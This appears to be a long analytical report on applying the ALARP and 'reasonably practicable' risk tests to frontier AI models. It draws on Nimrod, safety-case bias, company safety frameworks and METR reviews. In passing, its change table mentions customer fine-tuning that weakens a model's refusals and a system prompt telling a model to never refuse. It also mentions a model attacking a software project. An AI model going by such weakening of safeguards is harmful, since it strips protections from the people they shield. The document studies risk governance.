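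The safety lawyer Greg Smith (2016), in *Reflections on Safety*, disputes the claim that the new statutes changed the test. The statutes' designers kept the words "reasonably practicable" because courts had settled what they meant. Smith cites *Slivak v Lurgi* (2001), in which Justice Gaudron described weighing the likelihood of a risk against the cost, time and trouble of averting it. In *Baiada Poultry v The Queen* (2012), which followed the death of a subcontracted worker during forklift operations, the High Court held that a company's legal right to instruct its contractors showed that instructing them was possible, but not that it was reasonably practicable and therefore required.

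The regulators have the better legal argument. Robinson also repeats the view of Andrew Hopkins, an emeritus professor, that ALARP does not exist in law, but ONRSR points out that Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulations use the term. The practice the pair describe is a misuse of ALARP, though it may be a common one. R2A complained in 2022 that most Australian jurisdictions were still trying to keep a target level of risk.

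### One misuse risk under each reading

Suppose a developer decides to accept up to a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model helps someone kill 1,000 people. It estimates the chance at 1 in 20,000. For £20,000 a year it could add a second filter for suspicious requests, which would halve the risk. (All these figures are invented.)

Under the target-risk reading, the estimate is half the limit, so the developer releases the model without the filter.

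Under the precautionary reading, the developer lists the measures it could take: withhold the model, remove dangerous material from the training data, vet users, or add the filter. It then looks for a good reason to leave each one out. It finds no such reason for the filter, because the attack is not fanciful and £20,000 is a small expense compared with 1,000 deaths.

A developer applying ALARP as HSE describes it would value the filter, using HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million per death, at

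1/20,000 × £1,000,000,000 × 1/2 = £25,000 a year

The filter costs less than the harm it averts, so it would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The British and precautionary readings both require it, and only the developer that stopped at its target risk does not install it. The table shows what happens if the same filter costs more.

| Yearly cost of the filter | Target-risk reading | ALARP with a factor of 10 | Precautionary reading |
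|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| £100,000 | Optional | Compulsory | Probably compulsory |
| £5 million | Optional | Optional | Unclear without a probability |

The middle row depends on the disproportion factor. ONRSR starts from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, which suggested a factor of about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for higher ones. With a factor of 2, the developer would need to spend no more than £50,000, so it could decline the £100,000 filter.

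A developer could also get the British answer wrong by considering only the risk to each person. Britain has about 70 million people, so an attack that killed 1,000 of them would kill 1 in 70,000. Multiplying that by the 1 in 20,000 chance of an attack gives each person a yearly risk of 1 in 1.4 billion. This is far inside HSE's broadly acceptable band, so the developer might think it doesn't need to do more. HSE's withdrawn guidance guards against this error by telling inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately. The duty holder must adopt a measure if it is reasonably practicable on either basis.

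Putting elimination at the top of the list may achieve less than expected. In ONRSR's worked example, a rail freight company reviews how it loads its trains, because an unbalanced load could cause a derailment. It considers stopping the activity but rejects this as unrealistic because delivering freight is its core business. It then buys automated loading equipment, the more expensive of its two remaining options. A frontier AI developer could reject withholding a model just as quickly, because releasing models is its core business.

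### Which reading survives a poor estimate?

A modest error in the estimate could reverse the target-risk verdict in this example. If the true chance of an attack is 1 in 5,000, four times the estimate, the risk is over the limit and the developer should not have released the model as it was. An error of that size would not be surprising, given the 20,000-fold range in the earlier misuse calculation.

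The ALARP verdict on the £20,000 filter is much less sensitive to errors in the estimated chance. With a factor of 10, the filter stays compulsory unless the true chance is below 1 in 250,000, so the estimate could be twelve times too high without changing the verdict. If the estimate is too low, the case for the filter is stronger. The £5 million filter would become compulsory if the true chance were 1 in 1,000, twenty times the estimate.

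A developer following the precautionary reading can list possible safeguards and price them before anyone has estimated a probability. This is an advantage because a dispute about likelihood cannot delay the search for safeguards. But the developer still needs a probability, or some substitute for one, to decide which safeguards are reasonable.

One substitute is good practice, but there is little of it for the newest AI hazards. Another is to ask only whether the danger is real and not fanciful. That test works for cheap safeguards, and Mason accepted in *Shirt* that even an extremely unlikely risk can be foreseeable. But the test cannot justify a £5 million filter, because a danger with a 1 in 1,000 chance and one with a 1 in 10 million chance could both count as real.

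A presumption in favour of safety is more useful. Alongside its policy on the precautionary principle, HSE told major-hazard sites to adopt measures that are "prima-facie reasonable" when uncertainty is large. Under the same rule, a developer would have to justify leaving out a safeguard, and showing that nobody knows the risk would not be enough. But somebody still has to decide what looks reasonable at first sight, and people with different hunches about likelihood will decide differently.

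Robinson and Francis suggest gathering everyone who can control a hazard and having them agree on the highest level of precaution. They also say that people in risk workshops never agree about likelihood. The same people would probably also disagree about whether an expensive safeguard is reasonable, since that depends partly on how likely the harm is, though they might well agree on cheap ones.

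Procter also reassures engineers that due diligence allows a wrong decision if it was reasonable when they made it. That is fair to engineers. A developer that recorded a sensible argument against the £5 million filter might escape liability after an attack, but recording the argument would not have made the attack less likely.

The precautionary reading works better than a target risk for cheap and plainly useful safeguards, as does ALARP when a developer applies it properly. Decisions about expensive options, including withholding the model, still depend on a probability that nobody knows.

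### Numerical risk thresholds for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the fullest early case for using targets anyway. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. In the simplest version, a company whose estimate exceeds the threshold must bring the risk below it before going ahead, but may choose which safeguards to use. Robinson and Francis object to this method.

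Koessler and colleagues argue that a threshold makes self-deception harder. A company that estimates its risk before setting a limit has a strong incentive to decide that the result is acceptable, and fixing the limit in advance removes that option. Thresholds for different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, can also use the same unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company does not spend heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. Because a threshold does not prescribe particular safeguards, companies can look for better or cheaper ones as the technology changes.

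Their main argument against thresholds is that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, partly because the relevant knowledge is divided. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on potential attackers. A threshold also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. As one remedy, they suggest having separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that no one assessor controls the final figure.

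Society would also have to agree on a target level of risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries, a 100,000-fold difference.

A threshold's meaning also depends on which risks it covers. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A developer could do the opposite by splitting up its risks and comparing each one with the limit separately. Ten kinds of attack, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000, would all pass the 1 in 10,000 limit in the example above, although the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 2,000.

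Given these problems, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on capability thresholds. In 2024, companies did not appear to have clear numerical limits on risk, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies with capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found in 2026 that companies still tended to use capability thresholds.

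These can also become points at which developers stop reducing risk. Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards once 20% of novices can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure with the model's help. The trial described earlier found a rate of 15%, so the policy does not require them, although the true rate could plausibly be as high as 38%. Under SFAIRP, or under ALARP as HSE describes it, the developer would still have to consider a cheap filter.

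Unlike a list of precautions, a threshold limits how much risk may remain. In Cranenburgh's summary, a duty holder has shown due diligence once no further precaution is reasonable. That rule sets no limit on the remaining risk, so a developer could adopt every reasonable safeguard and still release a model that was far too dangerous. ONRSR addresses this by recommending both an upper limit and a duty to keep reducing risks that are already below it, much as HSE's three bands do.

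A frontier developer could use its own threshold in the same way, as a limit on what it may release and not as a sign that it has done enough. It would still have to rely on a poor estimate to judge whether a model was under the limit, but it could no longer use that estimate to justify leaving out a £20,000 filter.

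## ALARP arguments written after the design is chosen

A developer can apply ALARP correctly and still approve the model it has already built. Safeguards usually cost more to add as a design takes shape, so the later a developer compares costs with benefits, the fewer safeguards look reasonably practicable. The developer also draws up the options, makes the estimates and decides when to stop looking for others.

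### One safeguard at two prices

Suppose a developer could remove detailed material about dangerous pathogens from a model's training data. It thinks the model will create a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £5 billion catastrophe while in service, and that removing the material would halve this chance. (The figures are invented.) The benefit is

1/1,000 × £5,000,000,000 × 1/2 = £2,500,000

With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must spend up to £25 million. It could clean the data for £2 million before training, but if it waited until afterwards, it would also have to retrain the model, which costs another £150 million.

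| When the developer considers it | Cost | Most the developer must spend | Is it required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | £2 million | £25 million | Yes |
| After training | £152 million | £25 million | No |

The benefit is the same in both rows. The safeguard would be compulsory after training only if the disproportion factor were at least about 61, roughly twice the highest that pipeline operators have used. A cheaper substitute, such as a filter on users' requests, might still pass the test, but it would leave the knowledge in the model.

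British regulators accept this effect. HSE noted in its withdrawn guidance for major-hazard sites that a measure it would require at a new plant may not be reasonably practicable at an existing one. Its guidance on COMAH sites suggests that larger cuts in the risk of mass casualties may have to wait until the plant wears out and safer alternatives replace it. That is sensible for an old chemical works, because spending £152 million to avert £2.5 million of harm is a poor use of money regardless of who is to blame for the late start.

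AI companies replace their models much faster than chemical companies replace their plants, so waiting for the next model might take only months. But waiting helps only if the developer considers the safeguard before it trains that model. If it always assesses the safeguard after training, it will find it too expensive every time. For each model, the developer saves £2 million and the public bears another £2.5 million of expected harm.

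A developer that starts its ALARP argument early can still reach the answer it wants, because HSE lets duty holders decide how to demonstrate that their risks are ALARP. If the developer estimated that cleaning the data would cut the risk by 3% instead of half, the spending limit would fall to £1.5 million and the safeguard would be optional even before training. Perhaps nobody would know which estimate was better. The developer could also leave data cleaning off its list and compare only different request filters, or stop after installing one filter because nobody had suggested anything else. It could do any of this without being dishonest, since people who have spent a year building a model will more readily think of safeguards that let them release it.

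### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The best-known example of a safety case that approved an existing design is the one for the RAF's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

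He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage. According to the executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturers had introduced the danger in three stages, by fitting the original duct in about 1969, adding a further hot-air system in about 1979, and making in-flight refuelling permanent in about 1989. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression.

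Engineers began the Nimrod's safety case in 2001, more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, did the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

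BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were unresolved. The ministry's team then classified H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved BAE's work without having read any of its reports. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have alerted everyone.

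Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it appeared, because the permanent refuelling system was only about half that old and the RAF had been flying the aircraft much more intensively since the late 1990s.

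The people assessing the Nimrod had reasons to want it to pass, because a finding that the fleet was unsafe would have been expensive and inconvenient. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20%, and the replacement aircraft was so late that XV230 was still flying after it should have been scrapped.

Nimrod is good evidence of what can go wrong when people write a safety case for a design they already trust, but weaker evidence against the gross disproportion rule. The summary does not describe anyone deciding that a repair to H73 would cost too much. The people who wrote the safety case misjudged the hazard, so they never had to weigh the cost of fixing it properly. Haddon-Cave did not blame ALARP either. When a coroner recommended grounding the fleet until the ministry made certain repairs, Haddon-Cave said the coroner had misunderstood what ALARP meant.

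### Paper safety

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave described a culture of "paper safety", in which organisations put producing documents ahead of real safety. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted.

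Critics also call this ritual compliance, because people complete the required steps without expecting to learn anything. Lord Cullen heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation* reports that the nuclear taskforce's 2025 review also found a preoccupation with paperwork at the expense of real safety.

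Haddon-Cave included a warning from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York, that it is counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that engineers should have written during development. Kelly also described the "apologetic safety case", in which the writers explain away a system's faults so that nobody has to consider an expensive redesign. An ALARP argument written after training could easily take this form, since its writers can cite the cost of retraining as a reason to leave the model unchanged.

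### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, thinks the problem is built into safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Someone who has to make that argument will tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook the rest, which is confirmation bias. Leveson summarised her paper in 2014 on a mailing list for safety engineers, in a thread titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. She wrote that reviewers have the same bias as authors, and that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of the bias may be impossible.

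ALARP is especially vulnerable to this bias because the duty holder has to argue that nothing more is worth doing, which is easiest if it hasn't looked for further measures.

Leveson would prefer regulators to prescribe a process. Later in the same thread, Leveson argued that engineers who follow a required process do not choose what to show the regulator, so confirmation bias does not arise. That seems too strong, because engineers following a process must still use judgement, for example when they classify a hazard. The Nimrod team also had its own safety management plan and did not follow it. The regulations Leveson prefers also draw on historical precedent, and frontier AI has very little.

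Leveson also makes the more contentious claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison by itself would be weak evidence against safety cases, since drilling for oil at sea is more dangerous than most work under any system of regulation.

Even careful safety work may be unable to reveal a problem. Drew Rae, an Australian safety researcher, and colleagues call this "probative blindness": an activity makes people more confident that a system is safe without giving them much information about whether it is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. It runs a review that would pass 95% of safe models but also 90% of dangerous ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

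(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 9.5%

The developer has learned almost nothing from the review, although a long report with a favourable conclusion may look reassuring. A review that passed only 20% of dangerous models would have cut the chance that the model is dangerous to 2.3%. Before paying for a review, a developer could therefore ask what result would make it change the model. If it cannot think of one, the review will probably add only documentation.

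The hosts of The Safety of Work, a podcast on which Rae appears, describe the usual format of a safety case, which starts with a description of the system, then lists its hazards and controls, and finally explains why the total risk is tolerable. Authors who work in that order may find a missing control, but they have little reason to ask whether the designers should have built something else.

### Reverse ALARP

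Safety engineers use the term "reverse ALARP" when someone uses a cost argument to remove a safeguard or to justify not meeting accepted good practice. Suppose a developer runs a filter that costs £5 million and averts £400,000 of harm each year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the spending limit is £4 million, so the developer could have declined to install the filter. The developer now uses the same calculation to justify switching the filter off.

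British regulators are reluctant to accept this. In guidance that has been withdrawn, HSE treated any relaxation of safeguards as exceptional. It might agree to one if new evidence showed that a substance was far less toxic than previously thought, or if far fewer people were now at risk. HSE also advises that a duty holder cannot rely on cost-benefit analysis alone, or use it to undermine existing standards and good practice.

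This makes safeguards easier to refuse than to remove, which could discourage a developer from trying a new one. HSE's exceptions suggest a fair solution. If tests show that the filter blocks hardly any dangerous requests, the developer has learned something about the safeguard and can reasonably drop it, but it can't reasonably do so merely to save £5 million.

The rule also depends on a regulator that knows which safeguards are in place. Without one, a frontier developer could remove a safeguard and nobody outside the company would notice.

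### Safety cases for frontier AI

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers justify their models only after building them, much as Haddon-Cave complained about the Nimrod. They trace the habit to the research that companies and governments rely on. Clymer and colleagues, for example, tie their safety case to a "deployment window" and concentrate on decisions about release, though they say developers could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues warn that such work could drift into paper safety, but accept that the researchers test models rigorously and do not intend to write confirmatory documents.

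Some researchers have proposed a separate safety case for pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a large body of data. This would help with the cost problem, because the developer would consider cleaning the data while doing so was still cheap. Feakins and colleagues object that dividing the argument by stage obscures how decisions at one stage affect the next. They prefer a single case that runs from the start of development until the developer retires the model, and they want managers to consider the dangers of a new type of model before anyone builds it.

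Their evidence comes mainly from company policies and published papers, many of which only sketch safety cases. It shows what researchers think a safety case should contain. A company might make careful safety decisions during training and not publish them, so the evidence cannot show how often developers leave those decisions until the end.

One of their examples shows how easily an early option can be overlooked. They consider a model that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and trace the danger to its training data. They reason that there is too much data for developers to design the danger out completely, then move on to training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Elsewhere they mention changing the training data, but here they do not ask whether removing part of the material would be worthwhile, even though halving the risk was well worth £2 million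 in the calculation above.

### What twelve companies have promised

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy describing how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement with each score.

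Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company using the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 51%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
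| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The weakest area in the last column is risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk to accept. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated tolerance sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards. Whatever risk remains becomes the acceptable amount, and outsiders have no earlier standard to compare it with.

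The companies also leave themselves a lot of discretion. Many promise to develop safeguards later without specifying them, and use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Some have weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from something like reverse ALARP without a record of changes. California law may encourage vagueness, because it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, and a developer that promises less risks fewer fines.

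These scores measure written commitments, not safety. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it has written down, that they checked only whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring required subjective judgement. They also took their benchmark from a paper led by one of them, Siméon Campos. A different benchmark would give different percentages, but companies that had not written down a risk tolerance would be unlikely to be scored as having one.

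### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers can sometimes correct a developer's account. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up AI research, but put the speed-up below a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but admitted that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

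In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had not made an ALARP argument, but the episode shows how much an author can influence a reader by choosing whether to describe a factor of 1.97 as less than 2 or as almost 2.

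METR had also reviewed Anthropic's February report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so a review can change a developer's argument as well as criticise it.

Anthropic still controlled much of what the public could see. METR's parallel study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers have to trust METR about the rest, although METR has less reason than Anthropic to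 make the models look safe.

The review also appeared nearly four months after the date of the models it assessed. That was soon enough to correct the record, but if a reviewer found a missing safeguard that late, adding it might no longer be reasonably practicable.

### Does ALARP encourage late arguments?

Defenders of ALARP can reply that its guidance forbids writing the argument after the design is chosen. HSE told duty holders to consider the whole life of a plant at the design stage. Researchers at York and the consultancy Adelard have argued since the 1990s that engineers should develop a safety case alongside the system. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, therefore reject the criticism that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end, although they take confirmation bias seriously. Habli and others also criticise AI developers for starting too late. This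 is consistent with the 2020 paper, because engineers know how to start early but AI developers have mostly not copied them.

This reply is right about the guidance, but a duty holder that ignores the guidance can still benefit, because once the plant or model exists, the ALARP test has to include the cost of changing it.

Another reply is that independent challenge can reduce the bias. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" despite what he had found, and recommended keeping them in a shorter form. He wanted the armed forces to write their own, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. In a 2013 speech to the *Piper 25* oil and gas conference, he said the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. But Feakins and colleagues report that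 the ministry later reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

How well a reviewer challenges the argument matters more than the reviewer's official status. QinetiQ was officially independent but did not read the reports. METR obtained private data, repeated a calculation and published its disagreement. Even so, nobody has shown how much good review affects accident rates. Habli and colleagues found that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, though they add that most safety activities lack good evidence because their effects are hard to measure.

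Any company that has to show it meets a standard will be tempted to favour its own product, so much of the fault is not specific to ALARP. Anthropic, for example, was defending its position relative to a threshold. ALARP offers some protection through HSE's presumption in favour of each safeguard. A company that never considered a safeguard cannot rebut that presumption, as the Coal Board found in *Edwards*.

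ALARP makes the problem worse by letting a developer count costs created by its own delay. A regulator could counter this by using each safeguard's cost at the last point when the developer could have adopted it cheaply. In the training data example, the developer would fail the test even after training, because it should have spent the £2 million. The regulator would still have to decide what to do about the finished model. Ordering a £150 million retraining would waste money in that one case, but a fine well above £2 million would remove the incentive to wait.

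It would be simpler to require developers to write a dated ALARP assessment before each large training run, listing the options they rejected and what each would cost. Outsiders would review it while the developer could still change its plans. The developer's options are cheapest before training, but that is also when it knows least about what the model will be able to do, so it would have to repeat the assessment after training.

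## Fixed designs and continuously updated AI models

A developer that repeats its ALARP assessment after training can judge the trained model, but will probably keep changing it after release. Mines, reactors and chemical plants, by contrast, change slowly enough for an assessment to stay accurate for years.

### What an ALARP judgement covers

An ALARP judgement applies to a particular system used in a stated way and environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls these conditions the scope of a safety case. For a frontier model, the scope would specify how the developer trained it, which safeguards are running and who has access.

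The judgement also applies to a particular time. Under *Journey to ALARP*, a Ministry of Defence presentation for its safety risk managers, staff declare a risk tolerable and ALARP "now". Later changes in law, standards or technology may invalidate the declaration.

A change in how long the equipment stays in service may also change which safety measures are required. In the ministry's worked example, equipment with 20 years left has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills two people. At £2 million per death, preventing the accident is worth £4,000 a year, or £80,000 over the 20 years. With a disproportion factor of 6, the ministry must spend up to £480,000, so it could decline a measure costing £600,000. If it ended up keeping the equipment for 30 years, the limit would have been £720,000 and it should have bought the measure.

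AI models have the opposite problem, because developers replace them so soon. Suppose a monitoring system costs £2 million to build and averts £100,000 of harm a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must spend up to £1 million for each year the system is in service. If it expects to replace its model after six months, the limit is £500,000 and it may decline the system. It can then repeat the calculation for every later model. If the calculation instead covers five years of successive models, the limit is £5 million and the developer must build the system. The result depends on whether the judgement covers one model or the whole series, a choice that seldom arises for a plant that lasts decades.

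### How nuclear regulation controls change

A nuclear plant's design basis is the fixed set of conditions and faults that engineers design the plant for and show it can withstand. It might include an earthquake of a given strength or the failure of a main pump. The operator's safety case also identifies the limits that keep the plant safe, such as a maximum temperature. ONR explains that Licence Condition 23 requires the operator to stay within those limits at all times.

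Licence Condition 22 requires the operator to control any modification or experiment that may affect safety. An older copy of the *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* defines "modification" to include repairs, replacement parts and alterations to the safety case. ONR can also impose a hold point, which stops the operator from continuing until ONR formally consents.

Small changes can add up, so Licence Condition 15 requires operators to review their safety cases periodically. ONR's *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, sets the usual interval at ten years. Over that time, standards and scientific knowledge are likely to change, equipment ages, and the operator learns from experience. The operator must compare its ALARP demonstrations with current good practice and make any further reasonably practicable improvements. ONR also expects interim reviews every one to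 three years to consider the combined effect of all modifications. Under ONR's *LC 15*, a 2025 inspection guide, operators should also carry out exceptional reviews, for example after an incident, and have someone independent assess the scope and outcome of every review.

These rules allow for changes to a reactor, but they depend on the operator knowing what it has changed. ONR warns that numerous changes can make a plant's design basis difficult to identify. It also cites an international standard under which an assessment can support safety only if its assumptions remain valid and it describes the plant as it actually is.

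### What changes in a model after its assessment

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that conventional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. General-purpose models often have none of these. The table lists five kinds of change and, for each, the premise of the earlier judgement that no longer holds.

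| Change | Invented example | Premise it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The developer trains the model further and releases it under the same name | The system in use is the one the assessor tested |
| New system prompt, the standing instructions for a model | A games company tells the model to play a character who never refuses | The model behaves in use as it did in the tests |
| New tools | An assistant gains a web browser and a payment account | The assessor knew what the model could act on |
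| Fine-tuning, or further training, by a customer | A law firm trains the model on its own files, which weakens the model's refusals | The safeguards work as well as the developer measured |
| Unspecified use | People ask a writing assistant for medical advice | The assessor knew who would be exposed and how often |

A nuclear operator would know if somebody had changed its reactor core, but a company that depends on an AI model may not know when the model has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products run on another company's model, which the supplier may update without notice. If a hospital uses such a model to sort urgent cases, it has duties to its patients under the 1974 Act, but its assessment may describe a model that the supplier has already replaced.

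Changing a system prompt takes minutes and costs almost nothing. Under the broad nuclear definition, every such change that could affect safety would count as a modification that the developer would have to control.

A model with ten optional tools can run with 1,024 different combinations of them, and testing each combination for one day would take nearly three years. Assessors can group similar tools and concentrate on dangerous combinations, but they may not know which ones those are. Claude Mythos 5, for example, could attack a real software project only because it had internet access.

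Fine-tuning may weaken refusals that the developer trained into the model, but a separate filter on users' requests should keep working. The developer can test models that customers fine-tune on its servers, but not those that others fine-tune from published weights.

Unspecified uses are the hardest to exclude because a general-purpose model is meant to be used in ways nobody has specified. Buhl and colleagues accept this and expect that a frontier safety case will often cover many people using a system in open-ended ways. This scope describes the product accurately, but it gives the assessor little basis for estimating how many people will be exposed to a particular harm.

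A judgement can also become outdated when the model does not change. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that the parts of an attack that do not involve AI may become easier. If cheaper laboratory equipment doubled the chance that a model's advice led to a working weapon, the benefit of every safeguard against that advice would also double.

Frequent updates can also make a model safer. A developer can fix a flaw within days, and freezing a model to keep its assessment valid would preserve its flaws.

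### Measured pace and the length of a review

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

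Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may differ. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The index measures ability, not risk, but an assumption about risk shows why the pace matters. In the earlier misuse example, a model had a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 1,000 people, and a filter would halve that chance. With a factor of 10, the developer had to spend up to £250,000 a year on the filter. Suppose the developer declined a more expensive filter, and the chance then doubled either every year or every six months as it released stronger models.

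| Yearly cost of the filter | Rise in risk that makes it compulsory | Time if risk doubles every year | Time if risk doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500,000 | 2 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| £1 million | 4 times | 24 months | 12 months |
| £5 million | 20 times | 52 months | 26 months |

Each decision to leave out a safeguard is therefore valid for only a limited time, which is shortest for safeguards that only just failed the test. A review every ten years would come too late for all of them. A yearly review would come on time for the £500,000 filter at the slower pace but six months late at the faster one. A developer could estimate that time when it makes the decision, but would have to guess how quickly the risk grows.

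Developers also release models far more often than nuclear operators complete a full review. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 about four months later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. According to Understanding AI, METR estimated that GPT-5 could finish programming tasks that take a person three hours, and that Opus 4.6 could finish tasks that take 12 hours.

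In ONR's indicative timetable for a ten-yearly review, the operator finishes its plan two years before submitting the review, and ONR gives its decision a year after submission. The operator may need another two years to complete the remaining improvements. A developer that releases a model every four months would release nine in the three years between the plan and the decision.

That comparison exaggerates the mismatch, because a nuclear review also covers corroded pipes, staffing and radioactive waste. Reviews of AI are quicker. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. That review covered only one kind of risk, but it was published on 8 May, about three months after the report. OpenAI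 took about as long to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, so a developer may have moved on to another model by the time a reviewer finds a weak argument.

### The continuing duty

Defenders of ALARP can reply that the duty continues after the first assessment. HSE's withdrawn guidance for major-hazard sites described a "continuing duty" to review risks and possible safeguards as circumstances, technology and knowledge change. It also expected duty holders to adopt new safety technology unless they could show unequivocally that the cost was grossly disproportionate. ONR's current guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, also treats ALARP duties as ongoing.

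The reply is correct about the law. A developer under an ALARP duty could not defend a dangerous new version with an assessment of the old one. The duty also becomes more demanding as safeguards become cheaper. In the example above, if a small new model could do the work of the £5 million filter for £200,000 a year, the developer would have to use it even if the risk had not changed.

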